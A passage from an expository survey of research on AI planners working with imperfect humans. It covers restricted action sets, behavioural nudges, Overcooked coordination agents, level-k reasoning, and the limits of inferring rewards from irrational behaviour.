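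This method accounts for later mistakes without a model of the person, because the results of each trial already reflect those mistakes. If people choose badly from large sets of actions, those sets give poor results and the search moves towards smaller ones.

In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games in which they tried to contain a forest fire on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step they chose one burning tile to put out. Results were best with ε at about 0.1, when the average return was 29.65% better than that of people playing alone and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent alone.

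Most of the first figure is what people would have gained by letting the AI play for them. The 2.31% is more interesting because it means people added something. Players could also see the game state that the AI's scores depended on, so they were presumably better than the AI at choosing between tiles it scored about equally. This was one simple game, and the search needs a lot of data. One demonstration drew 30,000 results from the records, nearly twice the number of games people had played.

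### Changing how the next step looks

Some people know what to do and still don't do it. A patient with an injured shoulder may want it to recover but skip her exercises because they are unpleasant now and the benefit is far away. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) model such a person as solving an MDP of her own, with a low discount factor γ or an exaggerated sense of the burden. The machine tries to change these parameters briefly. It might ask her to imagine a future event as if it were happening now, which should raise γ, or offer a badge to offset the burden.

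Take a simple case of their model. Recovery is worth 10, each session counts as −1, giving up is worth 0, and every session brings her one step closer. With k sessions to go, carrying on is worth

10γᵏ − (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

| Sessions to go | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −0.1 |

If her own γ is 0.5, she exercises only when one or two sessions remain. Suppose a prompt raises γ to 0.8 for one decision. The machine should then prompt her only when three or four sessions remain, because with five or more left, a prompt wouldn't get her to exercise. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always has three stages in this order: prompts don't work, prompts work, and she needs no help. Any of these stages can be empty, and if the penalty for prompting is large,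 the machine starts later.

The simple model also provably gives the right prompts for many people whose behavior is more complicated, including some who might drop out for several different reasons. The model doesn't have to predict everything a person does, as long as its errors don't change what the machine should do.

However, the model still assumes that she plans perfectly, given her own γ and her own sense of the burden. Nofshin and colleagues tested what happens when she doesn't, using simulated people who were Boltzmann-rational. When β was 20, which made serious mistakes rare, the machine's average reward in the sixth round of learning was −7.2, compared with −16.0 for the best alternative method. When β was 5, the figures were −24.3 and −23.4, so the method no longer had an advantage. When the mismatch between the model and the simulated person was small, the method beat the alternatives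 for 9 of the 12 kinds of mismatch tested. No real people took part, and the simulated people never got used to the prompts, although real people often do.

### Does this kind of help stop people learning?

A machine that always sends the novice Left keeps her from reaching the later choice, so she never finds out that Right is the better option there. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Help that maximises the immediate result may keep learners out of the situations they most need to practise.

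The problem is that the planner treats Vᴴ as fixed. Suppose five tries at the later choice would teach the novice to go Right. She earns 0 on average per try instead of 0.5, so she loses 2.5 points while learning. After that she earns 1 per game instead of 0.5, and she recovers the loss in five more games. A planner that included her skill in the state would send her Right if she was going to play more than ten games. It would need an estimate of how quickly she learns, and the chess records were not used to make one.

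In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri studied how the form of advice affects what people learn from it. Players drove a simulated electric car and decided where to stop and how much to charge, without knowing exactly how bad the traffic would be. Some players received precise instructions, for example to stop and charge 60%. Others received a broad rule, for example to charge enough for this stretch of road and the next, and had to work out the number themselves. Both kinds of advice came from the same optimal policy.

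In the larger of two experiments, 400 people played two rounds with advice and then three without. A score of 1 means the best possible time and 0 the worst:

| Round | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Later, without advice: same roads, different traffic ranges | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Later, without advice: a longer, unfamiliar route | 0.86 | 0.86 |

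The middle row supports the objection. People who had followed precise advice did worse than the others once the advice stopped and the task changed a little. But this row covers only players whose advice came without an explanation, and a slightly more specific version of the broad rule scored 0.76, which was not significantly better than precise advice. In the smaller experiment, with 90 people, those given precise advice still did better on the route they knew. They did worse on a longer route, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither experiment included a group that never received advice, so the results can't show that precise advice leaves people less skilled than no advice would.

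The kitchen game gives some support to the opposite view. Players who saw the tip "Server should cook twice" also worked out parts of the optimal policy that the tip didn't cover, such as having the server chop only once. But the tip stayed on the screen, so the experiment didn't test how they would have played without it.

How people use the help may matter as much as its form. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines people who talk to an AI coach while playing Connect Four or Othello, and relates what they say to how well they play without it. It separates requests for the answer ("what's the best move?") from questions about a move they already have in mind ("is b7 good?"). Such a link could arise because people learn more from some questions than others, or because better players ask different questions.

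### Help against a person's wishes

People who receive a tip still decide whether to follow it. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the kitchen study, quotes players who distrusted the advice, tried it when they got into trouble, and then kept following it. Others tried it, did worse, and stopped following it.

Limiting people's choices is more restrictive than giving them advice. A driver who sees that the road ahead is flooded can ignore a navigation app, but she would be stuck if every action left to her led into the water. Straitouri and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing the results of different values of ε. If people often know something the machine doesn't, larger sets of actions will do better and the search will find them. But the system uses one ε for every state, and a rare flood hardly affects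 an average over thousands of trips. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety.

Acting on a person's discount factor raises a harder question, because the machine is trying to change how that person weighs their own interests. Nofshin and colleagues say the method is only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the machine must not manipulate them or change that goal. This rules out the worst uses, but it doesn't settle what to do about a patient who wanted a full recovery in January and by March has decided that a stiff shoulder is tolerable. The model would treat her as short-sighted, though she may just have learned what the exercises are like.

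Even the chess assistant involves this kind of judgement, because its value function counts only wins, draws and losses. A club player may prefer a risky attack that she will probably get wrong to a quiet position that she will probably win, because she enjoys it or wants to improve. The assistant could show her both moves with her estimated chances after each. The experiment did not try this, and the software made the move for the player instead.

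## What happens when a planner expects its human partner to act optimally?

Suppose a robot and a human cook meet in a narrow kitchen corridor. If the robot goes straight, the team earns 10 points when the cook steps aside and 0 when she doesn't, because they block each other. If the robot takes a detour, the team earns 6 points whatever she does. The best joint plan is for the robot to go straight and the cook to step aside, so a planner that assumes she will act optimally expects 10 points and sends the robot straight. But if people step aside only half the time, going straight earns 5 points on average, which is less than the 6 from the detour.

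If she steps aside with probability p, going straight on is worth 10p on average, which is more than the detour's 6 only when p is above 60%. The false assumption does no harm above that level, but below it the loss grows as p falls, up to 6 per meeting.

The robot could also pause to see what she does. If pausing reduces its reward by 1, the robot gets 9 if she steps aside and 5 if it has to take the detour, so its expected reward is 5 + 4p. When p is 50%, this is 7, more than either of the other choices gives, and pausing is best for any p between 25% and about 83%. A planner that is certain what its partner will do sets p to 0 or 100%, so it never pauses.

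Expecting optimal play is much less dangerous with an opponent than with a partner. Carroll and colleagues compare two small games. In one, the players are rivals, and the AI picks the move with the best worst case, which guarantees it at least 3. If the human makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the other game, both players receive the same reward, and the AI picks the move that leads to 8 if the human does her part. If she makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest score in the game. This helps explain why programs that had only played other programs could beat experts at Go and still make poor teammates.

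### Conventions that a newcomer cannot know

Those programs learned by self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. If S(π, π′) is the expected return when one player follows policy π and the other follows π′, self-play looks for the π that maximises S(π, π). Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe this as equivalent to assuming that the human acts optimally.

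In practice, the planner also assumes that its partner will choose the same optimal solution it does. Suppose the corridor is wide enough for two people to pass if both keep left or both keep right. Either rule is optimal, and copies of one program will settle on one of them by chance during training. A newcomer can be perfectly rational and still not know which rule the robot follows. If she picks a side at random, she and the robot will collide half the time.

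Carroll and colleagues mention a stranger convention. Agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand immediately.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how much these accidents matter in the simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. They ran self-play ten times in each kitchen, changing only the random numbers. They then paired agents from different runs:

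| Kitchen | Score with its own copies | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, a small shared space | 253 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit, where players can pass onions over a counter | 158 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring, a narrow loop | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve soup alone | 200 | 10 |

These agents had all learned to play well and wanted the same thing, but they failed together because they had learned different ways of playing. In another of the study's tasks, four agents had to spread out to four destinations, which they can do in 4! = 24 ways. Agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with other agents. To predict a partner, a planner therefore has to know both that she is competent and which of several good plans she is following.

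### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues introduced this version of *Overcooked* in 2019 to test what happens when the partner is a person. Each soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and it earns both players 20 points. Their repair was to train an agent with a model of human play:

1. Record pairs of people playing together.
2. Train a network on these records by behavioural cloning.
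3. Put this network in the game as the partner and train the agent by reinforcement learning, which maximises S(π, πᴴ) in place of S(π, π).

In the third step, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often never learned to cook, because the model earned points without them. So in four of the five kitchens, the agents began with self-play and gradually moved to training with the human model.

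In simulation, the researchers tested the agents with a second human model, trained on different recordings. Self-play agents did drastically worse with it than with copies of themselves, and struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. The agents that trained with the first human model did much better.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, one with the human model, and one by population-based training, in which a few agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its advantage over all the kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training).

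These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way on purpose. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was also smaller with people than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In the small kitchen, people learned where not to stand. Similarly, a robot that doesn't give way can raise the corridor's p because people learn to step aside, but its score doesn't measure the extra work they do.

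Even with a realistic human model, a planner can fail if it treats the model's predictions as certain. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that searched for the best response to a fixed model of its partner. It did well when its partner was that exact model. When it planned for one of two cloned models and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both models always took their most likely action, which kept the calculation manageable but meant that the planner did not plan for any other.

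### Training with many partners

Records of human play are expensive to collect, but they may not be essential if the human model helped in the 2019 results mainly by being erratic, which exposed the agent to more situations in training. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because population-based training had not helped. But their population had only three agents, which learned together and could share conventions.

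Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called fictitious co-play that creates much more variety:

1. Train several agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent early, midway and late in its training, to get partners of low, medium and high skill.
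3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from this collection.

The new agent maximises the average of S(π, πᵢ) over the partners πᵢ. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. In the corridor, it would meet some partners who step aside and others who don't, and it could learn that it helps to pause and look.

Tests by Kang and colleagues show that agents trained to work with many partners do better with unfamiliar partners but worse with those that know their habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 166 with separately trained agents of the same kind, compared with 41 for self-play agents. With their own copies, they scored 159, compared with 287 for self-play agents.

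Training an agent with varied partners helps only if their behavior covers what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen that has both ingredients. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored her choice and added onions to her tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had differed in skill and habits, but they had all learned from the same reward, so none had preferences of its own.

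People also vary in their conventions, so an agent that learned the most common human convention would still suit only some of them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents, and they did not all play the same way. Only one agent scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, and it had trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions.

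Kang and colleagues train partners with different conventions by penalizing each partner for coming near a certain state, such as standing at a particular spot, so that it has to find another way to do the job. The method gradually stops penalizing states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, because partners who cannot cook teach the agent little. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 333 with its copies and 316 with separately trained agents, so here the agent became adaptable without losing performance.

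### Results with people in 2026

In the study by Kang and colleagues, forty people played one-minute games. The new agent scored highest in all five kitchens, while each earlier method did well in only some of them. It also had the fewest collisions per soup, and people rated it the smoothest to work with.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, kept the training partners the same and changed how the agent used its experience of them. Their agent has two levels. The upper level watches the partner and selects one of five or six "skills", and the lower level carries out the selected skill. During training, the lower level earns a bonus for making each skill produce different actions, because otherwise all the skills tend to become the same behaviour. Twenty-four people played with this agent and with an earlier two-level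 agent that lacked the bonus:

| Kitchen | Earlier agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the gains range from less than one soup to about three. Both agents trained with varied partners, so such training does not guarantee that an agent will learn to respond differently to different people.

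The largest of the three studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), had 73 participants. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They generated kitchens at random, trained several self-play agents across them, and saved copies of each agent from early, middle and late in training. They then trained the final agent with these partners in the same range of kitchens. This agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating what its partner is about to do.

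Each person played with six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher on average than each of the other five. People also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically in the kitchens where people played with them. This is strong evidence that broad training can produce a better partner than training in one kitchen. The experiment does not measure the harm of assuming an optimal partner, because none of the six was an ordinary self-play agent trained in a single kitchen.

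The new agent had also learned something close to the corridor calculation. In one situation, it is holding an onion near a pot that contains one, while a pot further away contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually drops the onion in the near pot, since the partner can be expected to bring the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the far pot and complete that soup itself. Zhang and colleagues observed this with artificial partners. When the agent played with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely followed how much experience they said they had with the game. Zhang and colleagues add that the agent tracks general skill better than it tracks what a particular partner is about to do.

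### Partners with human delays

Early copies of a self-play agent play badly because they haven't finished learning, while people often play fast games badly for other reasons, such as slow reactions. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) therefore train partners to play as well as they can under human limits.

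The game is a lunar landing in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The agent controls the main engine and trains with 45 simulated partners. Each partner sees the craft with a delay of about 80–110 milliseconds, and its key presses take another 60–80 milliseconds to have an effect. It must then wait about 120–150 milliseconds before starting another action. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The delays and thresholds vary between partners and come from research on human perception and movement.

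In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and the researchers compared their play with that of simulated players on 22 features. On a combined measure of distance, the constrained players were 4.1 from the people and the unconstrained players were 7.4, while two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for constrained players and 6.12 for unconstrained players. But the constraints did not reproduce other human habits. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, compared with 131 for the constrained players, and spent more time doing nothing.

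It is not yet clear that training with constrained partners produces a better teammate. When the researchers paired agents with new simulated partners, those trained by fictitious co-play and population-based training scored 48 and 35 points lower, respectively, with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they had trained with. Agents trained with constrained partners scored 63 points higher with unfamiliar kinds, but constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so switching to other partners was bound to be easier. Averaged over all four kinds of partner, the three methods scored about the same, with 251 for training with constrained partners, 252 for population-based training and 244 for fictitious co-play. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people, which will also show whether rankings from simulated partners hold for human ones.

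### Level-k reasoning

All these training partners follow fixed policies, but a person in a corridor also thinks about what the robot will do. Level-k reasoning, a model from economics, describes this as a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-0 person ignores the other party. A level-1 person expects the other party to be at level 0 and chooses her best response. A level-2 person does the same for a level-1 party, and so on.

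At level 0, the cook walks straight on as though the corridor were empty. At level 1, she expects the robot to do that, so she steps aside. At level 2, she expects the robot to step aside for her, so she walks on. Deeper reasoning therefore doesn't make her steadily more likely to step aside, and a planner has to estimate her level to choose its action. If she can only be at level 0 or level 1, the robot should go straight on only when the probability of level 1 is above 60%.

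*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) applies this idea to shared control, in which a person and a robot move the same device at the same time. Before they start, a computer builds a set of alternating human and robot policies. The level-0 human policy is the best way to do the task with no robot present. The first robot policy is the best response to that human policy, and each further policy is a best response to the other party's latest policy. Full rationality corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other.

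While the two work together, the robot compares the device's movement with the movement each human policy predicts. It raises the probability of the policies that predict well, and gives old evidence less weight so it can adapt if the person's behavior changes. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the policies.

A robot can do better by weighing every possibility than by acting only on the most likely one. Suppose the robot in the corridor thinks there is a 55% chance that the cook is at level 1. If it acts on that level alone, it goes straight on and earns 5.5 on average. If it weighs both levels, it takes the detour and earns 6. In simulations of a standard control problem, weighing all the policies by their probabilities gave the robot a lower total cost than acting on the most likely policy or averaging its stored responses. No people took part in the simulations,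 and the method can describe a person only as a mixture of the policies in its set. Someone who is distracted, or who wants to move the device somewhere else, may not resemble any of them.

### What people think the machine is doing

A person who reasons about the robot has to work out its goal from its movements. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a person and a robot need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. They cannot talk, and the hydrant is closer to the person. If the robot expects her to take the closest tool whatever it does, it goes the long way to the extinguisher. But if it heads for the hydrant and she sees this, she can go for the extinguisher instead, which cuts the longer of the two routes from 12 steps to 9.

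In this model, the human partner infers the robot's reward by using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after every move, based on how she expects someone with that goal to move. In this version of level 1, she expects the robot to move as people do, not along perfect shortest paths. When 190 people played a game on an 8 × 8 grid and knew which goal to reach, the shortest path predicted only 45% of their moves, while a cloned model predicted 79%.

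The robot can use this model of her inference to make its goal clearer. Suppose it has two possible goals, one due north and one north-east. If it is heading for the north-eastern goal and starts by going north, its first steps fit both. Going east first makes the route no longer and shows her at once where it is heading. In an experiment with 300 people, those who watched ordinary agents identified the correct goal out of two only 55–60% of the time. People did much better with an agent trained to make its goal clear to someone who expects human-like movement.

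The main test was a game in which the person and the agent each had two possible goals and earned points by reaching matching ones. In simulation, the best agent depended on the kind of person it met:

| Simulated person | Self-play agent | Agent trained with cloned human model | Agent that also models her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays like the self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Ignores the agent's intentions | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
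| Infers the agent's intentions | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

A planner that prepares for a fallible partner loses points when the partner turns out to be optimal. The detour, for example, loses 4 points if the cook would have stepped aside. A planner that models the person's beliefs also loses points if the person isn't paying attention to the robot.

Yu and colleagues then assigned 400 people to five groups, each playing 30 games with a different agent. Self-play did significantly worse than every other method. Fictitious co-play and the agent trained with the cloned human model did about equally well, although only the latter used human data. The agent that modelled beliefs did significantly better than the others, so people in this game must have been interpreting the agent's movements to some extent. However, the agent's model of them came from earlier players, and Yu and colleagues point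 out that people's ability to infer an agent's goals may change after long experience with it.

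## Can a planner learn what people want from imperfect behaviour?

A model trained on records of a person's actions can predict what she will do in similar situations. It is much less useful to a robot in a new situation, or to one that could do the job better than she can. In both cases the robot needs an estimate of what she wants, which reward inference derives from her actions. After each action, the planner updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule. If it models her as fully rational, a single mistake rules out the true goal for good, as happened with the shopper who picked up the wrong jar of coffee. This becomes more likely the longer the planner observes her, since someone who makes the best choice 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of making fifty choices without a mistake.

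A planner that assumes people always act optimally can infer only goals that make every observed action optimal, including the mistakes. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every action optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if people's behaviour differs from this assumption in any way, the planner has no guarantee of finding a reward with the right optimal policies.

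### The Boltzmann model

Most methods therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational:

πᴴ(h | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, h, θ)) / Σₖ exp(β × Q(s, k, θ))

Here Q(s, h, θ) is the value of action h to someone with goal θ, usually calculated as though she will choose optimally afterwards, and the sum is over all the actions k she could take. If β = 2 and two actions have values of 1 and 0, as with the shopper's jars, she takes the better one 88% of the time. If the values are 1 and 0.9, she takes the better one only 55% of the time. If β = 0, she chooses at random.

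This model works well despite occasional slips. Suppose the shopper buys decaf nine times and ordinary coffee once, and the planner is comparing two goals, one that makes decaf worth 1 more than ordinary coffee and one that makes it worth 1 less. Each purchase of decaf multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by e², and the purchase of ordinary coffee divides them by e². The final odds are e¹⁶, or about nine million to one.

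If the jars look so alike that she takes the wrong one eight times out of ten, the same calculation gives odds of e¹², or about 160,000 to one, that she prefers ordinary coffee, and further visits will tend to raise those odds. The model assumes that errors are independent accidents, so each repetition of the same mistake counts as further evidence of a preference.

Skalse and Abate showed that, with unlimited data, the Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the person takes each action at least occasionally and her most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones. She meets this condition if she takes the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, but not if she takes the best action 45% of the time and one particular wrong action 53% of the time. If people really are Boltzmann-rational, the planner doesn't need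 to know β either, because a wrong β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not how it ranks policies.

This guarantee also requires the planner to know the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and it applies only to the environment where the planner observed the person. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward will still be correct if the transition probabilities change. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to use it in new situations.

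### A short-sighted visitor

People often break the condition by looking too few steps ahead. Suppose a visitor to a city wants lunch. A kiosk two streets away is worth 1 to her and a restaurant six streets away is worth 4, but she considers only places within four streets, so she eats at the kiosk.

A robot guide's model correctly values the restaurant at 4 for the woman the robot is guiding and gives equal probability to the kiosk being worth 1 or 4. The model assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, so it predicts that she would choose the kiosk 0.25% of the time if it were worth 1 and half the time if it were worth 4. After she chooses the kiosk for lunch once, the model gives a 99.5% probability that she likes it as much as the restaurant.

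If the kiosk could also be worth 6, then after five lunches there the robot would favour 6 over 4 by about 29 to 1. It would then have her preferences backwards and would take her to a kiosk even when the restaurant was next door.

The example follows one in *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), where a simulated person on a grid takes the smaller of two rewards because the larger one lies beyond her horizon. To measure how much such mistakes matter, they also generated 20 small MDPs at random and simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or overestimating the chance of good outcomes. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. The planner had to work out which of 64 possible rewards each person had. When it wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and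 kept its initial probabilities.

A planner's model of a person's bias doesn't have to be exact to help. In many cases, a planner that modelled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did a planner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon. A guide that modelled the visitor as looking three streets ahead instead of four would still be able to explain why she never reached the restaurant. It would learn little about how much she likes the kiosk, but it would not draw any false conclusions.

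### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

The guide needed to know in advance that the visitor was short-sighted. A planner might instead try to learn both what she wants and how she chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that her behaviour alone can never determine both.

They describe a person by a reward R and a decision procedure, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner sees only the policy. Suppose a woman always takes the stairs and never the lift. Let R be 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift. At least three accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

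- She has reward R and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- She has reward −R and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
- She has no preferences, and her decision procedure produces "stairs" whatever the reward is.

A helpful robot should keep the stairs clear on the first account and steer her to the lift on the second. On the third, it doesn't matter what the robot does. The same construction works for any policy, however complicated, if we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state. Any reward fits any policy, given a suitable decision procedure. Watching her in more places doesn't help, because her behaviour would be the same everywhere under each account.

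The Boltzmann formula has this ambiguity. Reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves β × Q unchanged, so a person who tends to choose what she likes has the same probability of choosing each action as a person with opposite tastes who tends to choose what she dislikes. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible but isn't inferred from the data.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Adding two minus signs to a program for any account of a person turns it into a program for the opposite account, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. The three accounts above are also about as simple as an account can be, because any account has to reproduce the person's policy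 and these contain almost nothing else.

A realistic account probably takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. A full account must specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They give arguments for this conjecture but do not prove it. It also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. The point about minus signs is damaging even without the conjecture.

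### Replies to the argument

One reply is to observe people in more revealing situations. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob is betting with great confidence, but he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. She may instead want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that he has the better hand. An observer could find out which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards.

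This would work in practice, but the observer is assuming that Alice pursues what she wants when she knows the facts. Someone who thought she always worked against her own wishes would draw the opposite conclusion from the same games. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting sensibly and no observation can establish them. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

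The argument rules out inferring a reward with no assumptions, so the practical question is which assumptions to make. Owain Evans and colleagues supplied a short list of possible biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data, while still assuming, for example, that people are close to rational. Chan and colleagues note that the benefit over the Boltzmann model was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to using a neural network in place of exact planning.

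Other kinds of data can also help. A planner could ask people what they want, although their answers can change even with the order of the questions. It could also look at how a decision was made. If Alice were a program, her code might show that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half. Someone would still have to establish that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and it is far harder to establish what something represents in a brain.

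A planner that assumes people are rational can also mistake its own influence on them for their preferences. Suppose an online shop shows someone manipulative advertisements until she buys a gadget. If the shop's software assumes that purchases are rational, it will infer that she wanted the gadget and advertise more gadgets. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a model that separates her reward from her decision procedure can at least represent what happened, by keeping her reward the same and attributing the purchase to the advertisements.

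### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that, with any of the standard models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a reward whose optimal policies are not exactly the right ones. They added that small errors would presumably lead to similar policies.

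In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the planner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

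A small error about a person's discount factor can lead a planner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a woman can go to work directly, which is worth 1 to her, or through a square, which is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the planner thinks it is 0.91. A second reward function is the same except that it adds 910 for reaching the square and subtracts 1,000 on the next step. With γ = 0.91, these changes cancel, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. The planner therefore expects the same behaviour under both reward functions and may settle on the second. With the true γ = 0.9, the changes add 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, so the second reward function makes the square much the better route.

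Wrong transition probabilities cause similar trouble. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor where trying to go right takes her straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each result averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so we cannot tell from her behaviour on this floor which reward is hers. On a dry floor, where she always goes straight, a robot should take her right under the first reward but not under the second.

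A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when the planner has watched only a limited number of choices. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, such errors can lead the planner to infer a reward with nearly the opposite ranking. For example, a person who values two options at 0.001 and 0 behaves almost exactly like one who values them at 0 and 0.001. With β = 2, they choose the first option 50.05% and 49.95% of the time, respectively. This result is less worrying than it sounds because the distance measure compares rankings and ignores the size of the stakes. The planner's mistake in this example would hardly matter to either person, whereas the woman sent by way of the square loses the whole value of her journey.

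Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, such as positions on a dial, then for any set of data there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the planner gets badly wrong. The person in the proof is drawn to exactly the dial settings that appear in the data and to no others nearby. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

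Their positive theorem keeps the error in proportion:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the person's actions and is zero when they agree. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

The theorem requires that exactly one reward fit the data best and that the probabilities be strongly log-concave in θ, with c measuring how strongly. Log-concavity roughly means that behaviour responds to the reward in a consistent direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

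For short-sighted people, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × A × r_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ( (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) )

where A is the number of actions, r_max is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the planner and the person. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40. A divergence of 40 would allow the person to keep doing things that the model considers practically impossible, so the formula guarantees nothing useful here. It becomes informative only when the two discount factors are very close.

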